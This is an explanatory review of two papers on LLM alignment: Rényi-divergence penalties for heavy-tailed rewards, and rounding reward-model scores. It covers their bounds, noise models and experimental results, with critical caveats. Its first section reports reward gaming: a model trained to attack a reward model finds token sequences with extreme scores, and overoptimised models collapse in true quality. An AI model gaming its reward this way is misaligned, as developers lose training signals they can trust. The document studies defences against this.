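In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence of order above 1, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily. They measure tails with an index θ that corresponds to p for a generalized Gaussian, and prove that limiting the Rényi divergence limits the average reward for every θ above 0. They also show that the reward of the best of n responses grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). Raising n from 10 to 1,000 triples log n, which multiplies this bound by 1.7 at θ = 2, by 3 at θ = 1 and by 9 at θ = 0.5.

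Because open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, Zhang and colleagues created heavy tails by raising the size of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. They then trained a small language model on these scores and used a stronger reward model to judge its answers. The stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. However, every run used the same penalty weight, and the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence for the same change in the language model. Some of the added stability may therefore come from a stronger penalty rather than a better-shaped one.

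In a second experiment, a language model trained to attack a reward model directly with arbitrary token sequences produced heavy-tailed scores without any transformation. A reward model's scores can therefore look light-tailed on ordinary text but still be extreme on text that an optimiser finds.

### Rounding the scores

Small reward errors can also mislead training. *Discretizing Reward Models* gives the example of a prompt asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. A popular reward model scored two correct answers, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah, at −1.3 and −19.3, and an incorrect one, Jack Sock, at −18.8. Reinforcement learning would push the language model towards Djokovic and away from Farah, even though both answers are correct. The paper proposes rounding the scores so that responses of about equal quality receive the same reward.

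The paper's first noise model assumes that quality comes in steps of size s and that the reward model adds uniform error between −s/2 and s/2. This reward model never ranks a worse response above a better one, but it almost always gives equally good responses different scores. Treating scores within some tolerance as equal removes some of these false differences but also hides some real ones. The paper averages the success rates for separating unequal pairs and for treating equal pairs as equal. Without rounding, this average can't exceed 5/6 for neighbouring quality levels, and it reaches 5/6 when the tolerance is two-thirds of a step. When responses are simply good or bad, rounding each score to the nearer level raises the average to 1.

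Under the paper's second noise model, which has Gaussian errors, rounding makes equally good responses tie more often but ranks fewer good–bad pairs correctly. Suppose good and bad responses are two standard deviations of the error apart. The raw scores rank 92% of good–bad pairs correctly and 8% incorrectly. After rounding, 71% are ranked correctly, 2.5% are ranked incorrectly and the rest tie. Equally good responses tie 73% of the time, up from almost never. The paper proves that rounding improves the average of the two success rates (good–bad pairs ranked correctly and equally good pairs tied) at every noise level, for every tolerance below one step. Both noise models describe errors in finished scores, so a developer can round the scores whichever loss produced them.

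Nobody knows the right cut-off points for a real reward model, so the researchers estimated the error in its scores. They scored each response four times with a random 2% of the network's units switched off, used the variation to estimate the error, and rounded the scores so that responses whose scores were probably close got the same reward. In reinforcement learning with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared raw and rounded scores in 24 settings, covering four reward models, three tests and two penalty strengths. Rounding was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 settings, and they counted the other 14 as level. One standard deviation is a loose standard with three runs per setting. In one of the 14 settings counted as level, rounding lowered average accuracy on maths problems from 51.6% to 33.4%, because one of the three rounded runs failed.
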